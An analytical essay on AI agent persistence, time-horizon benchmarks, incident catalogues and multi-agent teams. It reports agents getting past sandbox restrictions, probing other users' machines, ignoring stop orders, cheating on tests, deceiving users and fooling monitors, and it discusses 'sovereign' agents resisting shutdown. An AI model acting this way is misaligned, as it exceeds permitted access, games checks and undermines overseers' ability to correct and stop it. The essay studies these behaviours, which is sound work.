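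Zhao's analysis of these repeated runs suggested that, if anything, the chance of failure rises during a task. For five leading models on the older suite, the results were inconsistent with an average failure rate that stayed level or fell. On the newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis assumes, among other things, that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, which can't be tested with METR's data. The apparent rise could also come from tasks whose human times are a poor guide to their difficulty for AI.

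The 80% horizon depends heavily on how it is estimated. Zhao reports that it changes by about a factor of ten under a statistical model by Moss that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons is therefore good evidence against one half-life for all tasks, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 was good at recovering from mistakes. A user who gave it half-hour tasks should still have expected about one in five to fail, despite its 50% horizon of nearly five hours.

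### Long tasks, tidy tasks and real work

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took 16 hours or more, so few were long enough to test the best models of early 2026. When a model solves nearly everything in the suite, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to 50%. Cotra, who works at METR, says the researchers had also often guessed the human times for long tasks instead of measuring them. Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

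The tasks are also tidier than most work. An automatic check can score them, and none involves negotiating or coordinating with other agents. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the tasks as unrealistic and the sample of human testers as small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. This conclusion is too strong. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance on the messier half improved at a similar rate.

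OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal data that the company's agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Their 50% horizon on this work was thus probably no more than a few hours, while METR's tests at the time put the best model's horizon at about a week. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

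Naam uses these data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do. Part of the gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a few real changes to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider about two to eight hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume staff who know its systems, this difference could explain much of the gap, though METR's comparison used only a small set of tasks. It would not explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

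METR has since begun to test work that is harder to score. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including one on rating conceptual arguments. In the November update, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models, such as Opus 5.5, were still "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

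### Three horizons for one model

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the same tests gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

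A model's horizon is lowest if runs with cheating count as failures, highest if they count as successes, and in between if they are left out. METR wanted to know whether the model could have completed the task honestly, and none of these choices shows that. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. The two higher values also depend on extending the curve well beyond the length of most tasks in the suite.

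METR considers none of the three values reliable, though The Decoder reports that METR doesn't believe GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of other leading models. METR also notes that the instructions in a harness can affect how often a model cheats. This fits the results of ImpossibleBench, where models cheated much less when they could hand an impossible task to a person. Two models' measured horizons could therefore differ partly because the models respond differently to the same instructions.

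### What a long horizon says about persistence

Some persistence is probably necessary for a long horizon, because long tasks offer more chances to go wrong. An agent that could never recover from a mistake would have to get each step right 99.3% of the time to finish half of its 100-step tasks, and 99.93% of the time for 1,000-step tasks. If it repaired half of its mistakes, it could make twice as many and do equally well. The horizon rises whether a new model makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them, but only repairing them requires it to keep working after a failure. Using fewer tokens on each attempt can also raise the horizon, because the agent can make more attempts when a budget limits the run.

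Failed runs are more informative about persistence than the horizon is. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, so it could still stop too soon despite its much longer horizon. These counts don't prove that o1 gave up more easily, because it solved more tasks and its failures therefore came from harder ones. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use, but the horizon doesn't show how much each contributed.

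People may also be better than agents at recovering from mistakes. In the data Ord discusses, human testers succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their chance of failure had stayed constant over time, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (eight half-lives), but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that they may have been better at correcting earlier failures, but notes that mixing testers of different ability could produce the same pattern.

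A better test of persistence would vary the length of a task while keeping its steps equally hard, as PushBench did by varying the number of similar items requested. In METR's suite, longer tasks usually require more skill as well as more time. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing specialised code for graphics chips, and an agent could fail at that however long it kept trying.

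## Observations of single agents at work

Researchers who run a benchmark choose the task, the budget and the ways a run can end. In ordinary use, agents run into restrictions that nobody set up as a test, often while the user is doing something else. OpenAI learned from such use that its long-running model often kept trying where earlier models had returned to the user.

### An upload against instructions

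OpenAI designed this model to work alone for very long periods. About two months before publishing its account, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that existing tests hadn't detected.

In one internal evaluation, an AI model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. It had been instructed to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions instead and submitted them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Restrictions on its computing environment should have prevented the upload. Earlier models had given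 up at this step, but this one worked for an hour and found a way past the restrictions.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

If earlier models gave up on the upload, they had presumably attempted it too. In that case they also followed the wrong one of the two instructions, and the new model differed only in persisting longer and finding a way through. OpenAI describes the earlier models as both less persistent and unable to find a way through, so the comparison doesn't separate persistence from capability. The new model also didn't need a goal of its own, because the aim of publishing came from a document that belonged to the task. Some models in the trading simulation similarly obeyed the wrong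 one of two conflicting instructions.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a safeguard blocked its first attempt, it tried to get around the safeguard. It told the user it was doing this and wrote the same in its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that every step in a long run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would approve.

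After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. But the company gives no figures, and it also added new tests, closer monitoring and more controls for users, so the training may be only part of the reason the model later behaved better. Better memory is unlikely to have prevented the second incident, since the model wrote that it was working around the safeguard.

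The new monitor reviews a whole run instead of single actions, and can pause the run and alert the user. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring its user's other machines, then tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, its commands kept hanging, so it tried to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. The model evidently still tended to do more than the job required when it met an obstacle. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published.

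### METR's 44 incidents

A few examples from one company can't show how common such behaviour is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a larger collection, describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR compiled it for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
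|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models | 21 |
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Claude Opus 4.7 did part of the grading. In 25 of the 44 cases (57%), the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. These findings offer limited reassurance, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue.

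The 57% comes from a selected set of incidents, so it doesn't estimate how often agents deceive people. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own tests and kept the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Deceptive cases may well have seemed more interesting than crude ones. For the public cases, METR had an agent search through documents and included every case described in enough detail. Anthropic supplied 21 of those 24 cases, and 13 concern a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's agents may misbehave more than others, or Anthropic may publish more about them, and we can't tell which without knowing the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

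METR does have such a denominator for cheating in its tests. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on the report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives this figure as a minimum, and as a share of runs that *appeared* successful. The figure therefore depends partly on how often agents succeed honestly. Suppose agents pass by cheating in 8 of every 100 runs. If they also pass honestly in 42, cheating accounts for 16% of the passes, but if they pass honestly in 84, it accounts for less than 9%. A high share on hard tasks may reflect fewer honest successes as much as a greater readiness to cheat.

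METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The 44 selected cases alone could not support the word "routinely", but METR also drew on the companies' own tests and on the incentives that their training creates. Both findings concern agents going too far to complete an assigned task, as in ImpossibleBench and the shutdown experiments.

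*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that agents inside the companies often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and that METR knew of no company that strictly required human oversight of their actions. The quality of monitoring varied. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR infers that current models would find it very difficult to do the same, because they have to reason in writing to do hard things.

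### Two cases from outside the laboratories

Incidents in private use often become public only because the person affected talks about them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for her approval. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports that the agent instead began deleting hundreds of messages. She told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down by hand.

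Several failures would have looked the same to Yue. The agent may have lost the instruction to wait. Her messages may not have reached the model while it was busy, which would be a fault in the harness. Or the model may have read them and carried on. Only the last would be persistence against an order. With logs of what the model received and wrote, a user could tell which of these had happened, but users seldom have those logs to hand during an incident.

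Il Foglio also describes a hacking session that the security research team Unit 42 observed. When one attempt failed, the model judged the target to be of little value and looked for a better one, though no human had told it to switch. This seems closer to self-direction than anything Yue's agent did. But if the attacker wanted access to any worthwhile system, the model only chose a different means to the same end, whereas it drifted from its goal if the attacker wanted one particular system.

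### How long agents run and who stops them

Incident reports leave out the great majority of runs, in which nothing remarkable happens. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of a *turn*, which is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user.

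The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled in the following weeks or because people came back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that greater ability was the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious jobs, and the product itself was improving.

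The share of sessions in which the agent worked without step-by-step approval more than doubled between new and very experienced users, but interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach hundreds of sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more willing to leave it alone from the beginning.

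Claude Code often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by the reason for stopping, and the table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
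|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
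| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Two of these rows bear on persistence. When Claude Code stopped to request missing access, it returned the problem to the user, as OpenAI's earlier models had done when they met a restriction. Some of the people who interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive were probably ending work that should have ended sooner. But the table counts only stops, so it can't show how often the agent lacked access and looked for another way, which is the behaviour that worried OpenAI. Anthropic also acknowledges that the frequency of questions doesn't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

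Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also contrasts Claude Code's longest turns with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but this adds little, because a time horizon measures how long tasks take people, and Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable.

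Anthropic can see the individual actions of agents that other companies build on its models, but it can't link them into sessions, so it can't measure how long these agents run. Of nearly a million sampled actions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude made these classifications too. Anthropic checked them by hand and found that Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower.

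Newer figures show heavier use but do not show whether unattended runs have grown longer. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Those hours could consist of 1,600 turns of 45 seconds or two unattended runs of ten hours. The sample also averages fewer than two sessions per person, too few to track how one person's habits change. Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to make their own measurements. *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage records with GitHub activity and concentrates on the longest turns, though its data are also private.

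### Companies as their own witnesses

A company that reports on its own agents decides what to publish and when. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent exceeded its authorised access during a research task and entered an Australian government portal for health statistics. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't notify the Australian authorities until September, so a count of public incidents made in August would have left this one out. The government's investigation found no breach of patients' confidential data, and its 18 recommendations, published on 10 November, include mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour.

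A company can also fail to report incidents because it doesn't know about them. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in the July attack on Hugging Face to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If two companies publish every incident they find, the one with better monitoring will look worse because it will find more.

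METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators would then learn much more about why an agent kept going. To learn how often agents keep going, they would also need records of ordinary runs in which an agent met a similar obstacle and stopped.

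### Sovereign agents

All the agents described so far depended on someone else's computers and on a task someone had given them. *Sovereign Agents*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is about agents that might depend on neither. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) describes them as "agents that never stop".

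Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian news account, describes a report in which Ben Hayum calls the agents that escaped control in the summer of 2026 *persistent agents*. *Sovereign agents* would escape human control and pursue their own survival indefinitely. Hayum uses "persistent" more narrowly than usual, since an agent can also persist under close supervision. His report combines events, a developer's claim and forecasts, which differ greatly in strength as evidence.

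| Claim in the CNAS report | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Agents got past restrictions during security tests and attacked real organisations | Disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, produced an AI that can secure its own resources, reproduce and evolve without people | Its developers' own statement |
| Sovereign agents could obtain computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown | Projection from current abilities |
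| A varied population of such agents could become permanent actors in society and train more capable successors | Projection |

Only the first row describes documented behaviour, and Hayum doesn't class those agents as sovereign. He notes that agents' abilities were still limited when Conway launched but have advanced considerably since. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an earlier paper by Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), also describes agents that could pay for and extend their own operation as an "emerging prospect".

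METR's findings give the projections some support but also suggest that agents still fell short of them. METR uses *rogue deployment* to mean a group of agents operating without human knowledge or permission. It thought it plausible that agents inside AI companies in February and March 2026 were able and motivated to start a minimal one, but judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so these limits may already be out of date. Agents also might not need to escape. *On the Loose*, a commentary, reports that its author has met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release such agents deliberately.

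An agent could become sovereign in Hayum's sense without choosing its own goal at the start. Digi24 lists three ways an agent might become sovereign. Someone might tell it to survive, or give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or it might conclude that continuing to exist is the best way to carry out its mission. All three would give an agent extreme autonomy without self-direction, because a person has set the goal in the first two cases and survival is a means to a goal that a person has set in the third.

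An agent would show self-direction if it then changed its goals. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post credited to an AI agent, says that the CNAS report lists seven capabilities and treats two of them, an agent's ability to keep itself hosted and to change its own directives, as enough for minimal sovereignty. The agent says it meets the second criterion because it had edited its own job description that week, adding a recovery procedure to the program that supervises it. Its account is unverified, but the example shows that the criterion is broad, because an agent can change its directives to do its owner's work more reliably without changing its goal.

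## Teams of agents built to work together

Developers can give one task to several agents, so that the work continues when one of them gives up, uses up its budget or fills its context window. The persistence belongs partly to the team. If ten agents work independently and each has an even chance of quitting early, all ten will quit early in only about one in a thousand attempts.

### Coordinators, roles and peers

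Many teams have a coordinator, an agent that splits up the task, gives the pieces to sub-agents and combines their reports. The coordinator reads only these reports, which saves space in its context window, but any finding that a sub-agent leaves out doesn't reach the rest of the team.

Other teams have fixed roles, such as a planner, a programmer and a checker. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides some evidence for a separate checker. This 2026 study examined 193 runs in which single agents worked on command-line tasks. Runs with more checking tended to succeed, but the agents put less effort into checking than into their other duties and left it to the end. This correlation doesn't prove that a separate checker would help, because a failing agent may have little finished work to check.

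A flat team has no coordinator or assigned roles. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own workspace and context, and a forum where any agent could read and post at any time. The agents developed their own habits. From the first hour they labelled their reports with tags such as WIN and FAIL, and on one task, after one agent announced experiments in advance, 88% of its teammates began doing the same. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI has also moved away from strict hierarchies, that OpenAI's newer agents create a structure to suit the task, and that the company now trains some models alongside other agents.

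Wang and colleagues also tested teams in which sub-agents could share findings only through a coordinator and had to wait for it. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both flat teams and the same number of independent agents, whatever the budget. This is evidence against making a coordinator the only channel of communication, but it may not apply to teams with a coordinator whose agents can also communicate directly.

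Coordinators did better in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), where teams that started four or five workers scored higher than a solo agent on the programming benchmark ProgramBench. But the teams made at least twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain may come from extra work rather than better organisation. One type of team took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as the solo agent.

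### Work that outlasts the agents

A team of agents can continue a task after losing a member if it has stored what that member learned outside that agent. A replacement agent can catch up by reading posts on a shared forum, just as a later Claude Code session does by reading the progress file. A coordinator or the harness still has to start the replacement.

Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, built groups of three agents that remembered nothing from one turn to the next. The agents could send messages and edit a shared store of text, but the text decayed, so they could preserve it only by repeatedly rewriting it. In repeated runs with different models, the groups divided up roles, developed rules for coordinating and built increasingly complex imaginary worlds. A group can evidently continue a project that none of its members remembers. The agents had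 only a minimal prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether such groups would finish useful work.

The SwarmWorld experiment at MIT is a simulation in which the agents start out identical and nobody assigns them roles. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) attributes it to Pal, Wang and Buehler. The Vietnamese news site Soha describes a grid of 72 by 54 squares with 200 agents, raw materials such as chitin, cellulose and algae, and recurring droughts, storms and pollution. The agents had one long-term task, to invent devices and control programs that would make the environment more resilient. The researchers compared four conditions.

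| Condition | What the agents could do |
|---|---|
| Full culture | Talk, publish notes, teach, trade and edit the programs on each other's devices |
| No communication | Observe devices that others had left, and copy or reuse their programs |
| No explicit culture | Notice physical changes, such as a new device or a shrinking resource, but not copy programs, inherit skills or see who had built what |
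| Independent search | Work alone, with 100 agents in 100 separate worlds; the researchers took the best result on each measure |

Agents could build on each other's work without messaging each other. In one case, an agent made a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. Biologists call this kind of coordination *stigmergy*. Ants do it when they follow trails that other ants have left.

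The researchers then withdrew all the agents and exposed the devices to drought, pollution and storms, with nobody left to repair them. The score measured how well the devices kept providing their services. The shared world with no explicit culture averaged 0.0446, about 25% more than the 0.0356 for independent search. Without communication, the equipment itself persisted and kept running its programs. But it wasn't persistent in the way an agent can be, because nothing was left to try another approach when a device failed.

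This comparison shows an advantage from sharing a world, but it doesn't show that talking helped. Part of the advantage may come from having many builders in one place, since each isolated agent had to build everything itself. In a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, the paper claims only a "bounded form of swarm advantage", which is greatest when agents have to build and maintain a whole system of technology. Interaction is less valuable when the aim is only to find one record-setting device.

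### Whether one agent catches up if it has more time

Ten agents that each work for a day use about ten times as much computing as one agent that works for a day, so it isn't surprising when they do better. A comparison is more informative if the smaller group gets extra time or attempts.

Anthropic compared teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026). Understanding AI reports that the largest gain came between 1 and 10 agents and that gains beyond 10 were much smaller. When teams had only two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. Adding agents beyond about ten therefore mostly made the work faster.

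Researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley reached a different result in a paper released on 17 September. They compared several kinds of team with single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and the teams still scored higher on certain benchmarks. A team also completed one task that none of the single agents did. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. Understanding AI treats this as a challenge to the view that teams only save time, but cautions that the evidence comes from a few examples.

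The two results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic found that 10 or 30 agents can catch up with 100, while Microsoft and Berkeley found that one agent may never catch up with several. Both could be true if the first few teammates add something that extra time can't replace and later ones mostly get the same work done sooner.

Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this interpretation. The researchers gave agents 12 automatically scored tasks, from designing structures to writing fast code for graphics chips. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. The table shows its results on a machine-learning task scored out of 100.

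| Arrangement | Agent-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for 6 hours | 6 | 52.0 |
| One agent for 12 hours | 12 | 52.7 |
| Team of two for 6 hours | 12 | about 57 |
| Best of ten independent agents, 12 hours each | 120 | 69.1 |
| One team of ten for 12 hours | 120 | 79.0 |

Letting the same agent persist for six more hours added less than one point, while adding a teammate for the same six hours added more than five. The researchers varied session length only on this task, but a team of ten also beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. Both arrangements used ten agents for the same time, so the difference must come from what the teammates shared.

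Sharing can also hurt a team's performance. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's best solution within ten minutes after it appeared. Agents also agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. Copying spreads a good idea quickly, but a large team can settle on one approach too soon. When Wang and colleagues increased a team from 64 to 100 agents, its score fell on all four tasks they tried. Splitting the 100 agents into ten separate teams gave a better result on every one of these tasks, with gains of between 8% and 30%.

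A simple formula explains much of the advantage of separate teams. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of $N$ independent attempts is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $\mu$ is the average score of one attempt, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. An attempt can be made by one agent or by a whole team. On the machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For a budget of 100 agents, the formula gives

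$$52.1 + 2.51 \times 11.8 \approx 81.7 \quad \text{(100 single agents)}$$

$$79.0 + 1.54 \times 8.5 \approx 92.1 \quad \text{(ten teams of ten)}$$

The teams' predicted advantage is about 13%, and their measured advantage was 17%. A team of 100 agents counts as a single attempt, so it gains nothing from picking the best result and needs a much higher average score to compete. The formula correctly predicted whether teams or single agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It was less accurate where scores were far from normally distributed, for example because many runs had failed outright.

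The evidence about very large teams is limited. Wang and colleagues ran each team size above ten only one to five times per task. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so the decline may partly reflect a forum that stopped working well. But *MECoBench* (2026) found a similar rise and fall with one to five agents in simulated physical tasks, so crowding can begin even in small teams.

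Teams may also make success more reliable without making it faster. In a route-planning test, *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) found that a team reached the target quality in all 20 runs, while a single agent reached it in 16. Their median search times were nearly the same. The difference of four runs could be due to chance, although the team's final routes were also better than the single agent's in 18 of 20 runs.

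The benefit of a team also depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams helped little on tasks that a single agent already did well and much more on tasks that were still hard for it.

### How much work an extra agent adds

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agent failure, uses a formula from economics to estimate how well agents share work. If one agent does one unit of work in a given time, $N$ agents do

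$$W = N^{\lambda}$$

units in the same time. Economists call $\lambda$ the "stepping on toes" parameter. When it is 1, a task divides perfectly and ten agents do ten times the work. When it is 0, extra agents add nothing. According to Understanding AI, Ord estimates a value between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, close to economists' estimates for human teams.

| Number of agents | Work at λ = 0.5 | Work at λ = 0.6 | Work at λ = 0.7 |
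|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 |

With an exponent of 0.6, a team of 10,000 agents works about 250 times as fast as one agent, but each member contributes only 2.5% of what it would do alone, so the same job takes about 40 times as many agent-hours. The extra agent-hours may be acceptable to someone who needs an answer this week, but someone who can wait would do better with a small team.

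A single exponent can't describe all the experimental results. It implies that a larger team always does more, but Wang and colleagues' largest teams did worse. It also equates 250 days of work by one agent with one day of work by 10,000 agents, which the Microsoft and Berkeley results call into question. The exponent could rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

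The largest reported team worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a *singularity*, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that a singularity can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. That version counts as a solution under the official rules, though OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

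OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. It divided agents running on an unreleased model into groups, let agents communicate within their group, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid's flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. One group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems, gave them this result and replaced the model with a further-trained version during the run. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started.

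The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Each of the 10,000 agents averaged about 270 messages, or roughly three an hour, and 13 million tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

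OpenAI's proof is probably sound, but the written version remains in doubt. OpenAI released a paper and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the two don't match. In at least one place, OpenAI's paper makes a stronger statement than the code proves, so the software check doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

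On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a further result, that a singularity can form with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* noted that nobody outside their team had yet reported confirming it.

The proof doesn't show that OpenAI needed so many agents. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at the company, said he had no evidence that it did, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview. Understanding AI, which quoted the interview, suggests he may have meant that a single instance of the model would have found the proof eventually. Under Ord's range of exponents for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88 hours of work by 10,000 agents would equal between one and just over six years of work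 by a single agent. The exponent for OpenAI's unreleased model could be quite different.

Brown knows the model far better than outsiders do, but his estimate is a judgment, because OpenAI hadn't tested a smaller team on the problem. Running thousands of agents is so expensive that it hadn't done so, and *Avalon-M1* notes that nobody attempted a single-agent run. The controlled experiments give some reason to think he underrates the team, since teams helped most on long, hard tasks where agents could check their progress. They give no comparable reason to think that 10,000 agents were better than a few hundred.

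The staff also deserve part of the credit. They moved agents to the problem when it looked promising and carried ideas between groups that could not talk to each other. The agents had a great deal of autonomy in how they searched for a proof, but people decided what to prove and which leads deserved more effort.

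## Groups of agents that organised without being told to

Some agents have come together without anyone giving them a joint task, unlike the Navier–Stokes agents, which OpenAI's staff organised. The most visible example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that agents write the posts, comment and vote, while people mostly watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that more than two million agents had registered. Some early posts were about an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the public was quick to see consciousness in what the agents wrote.

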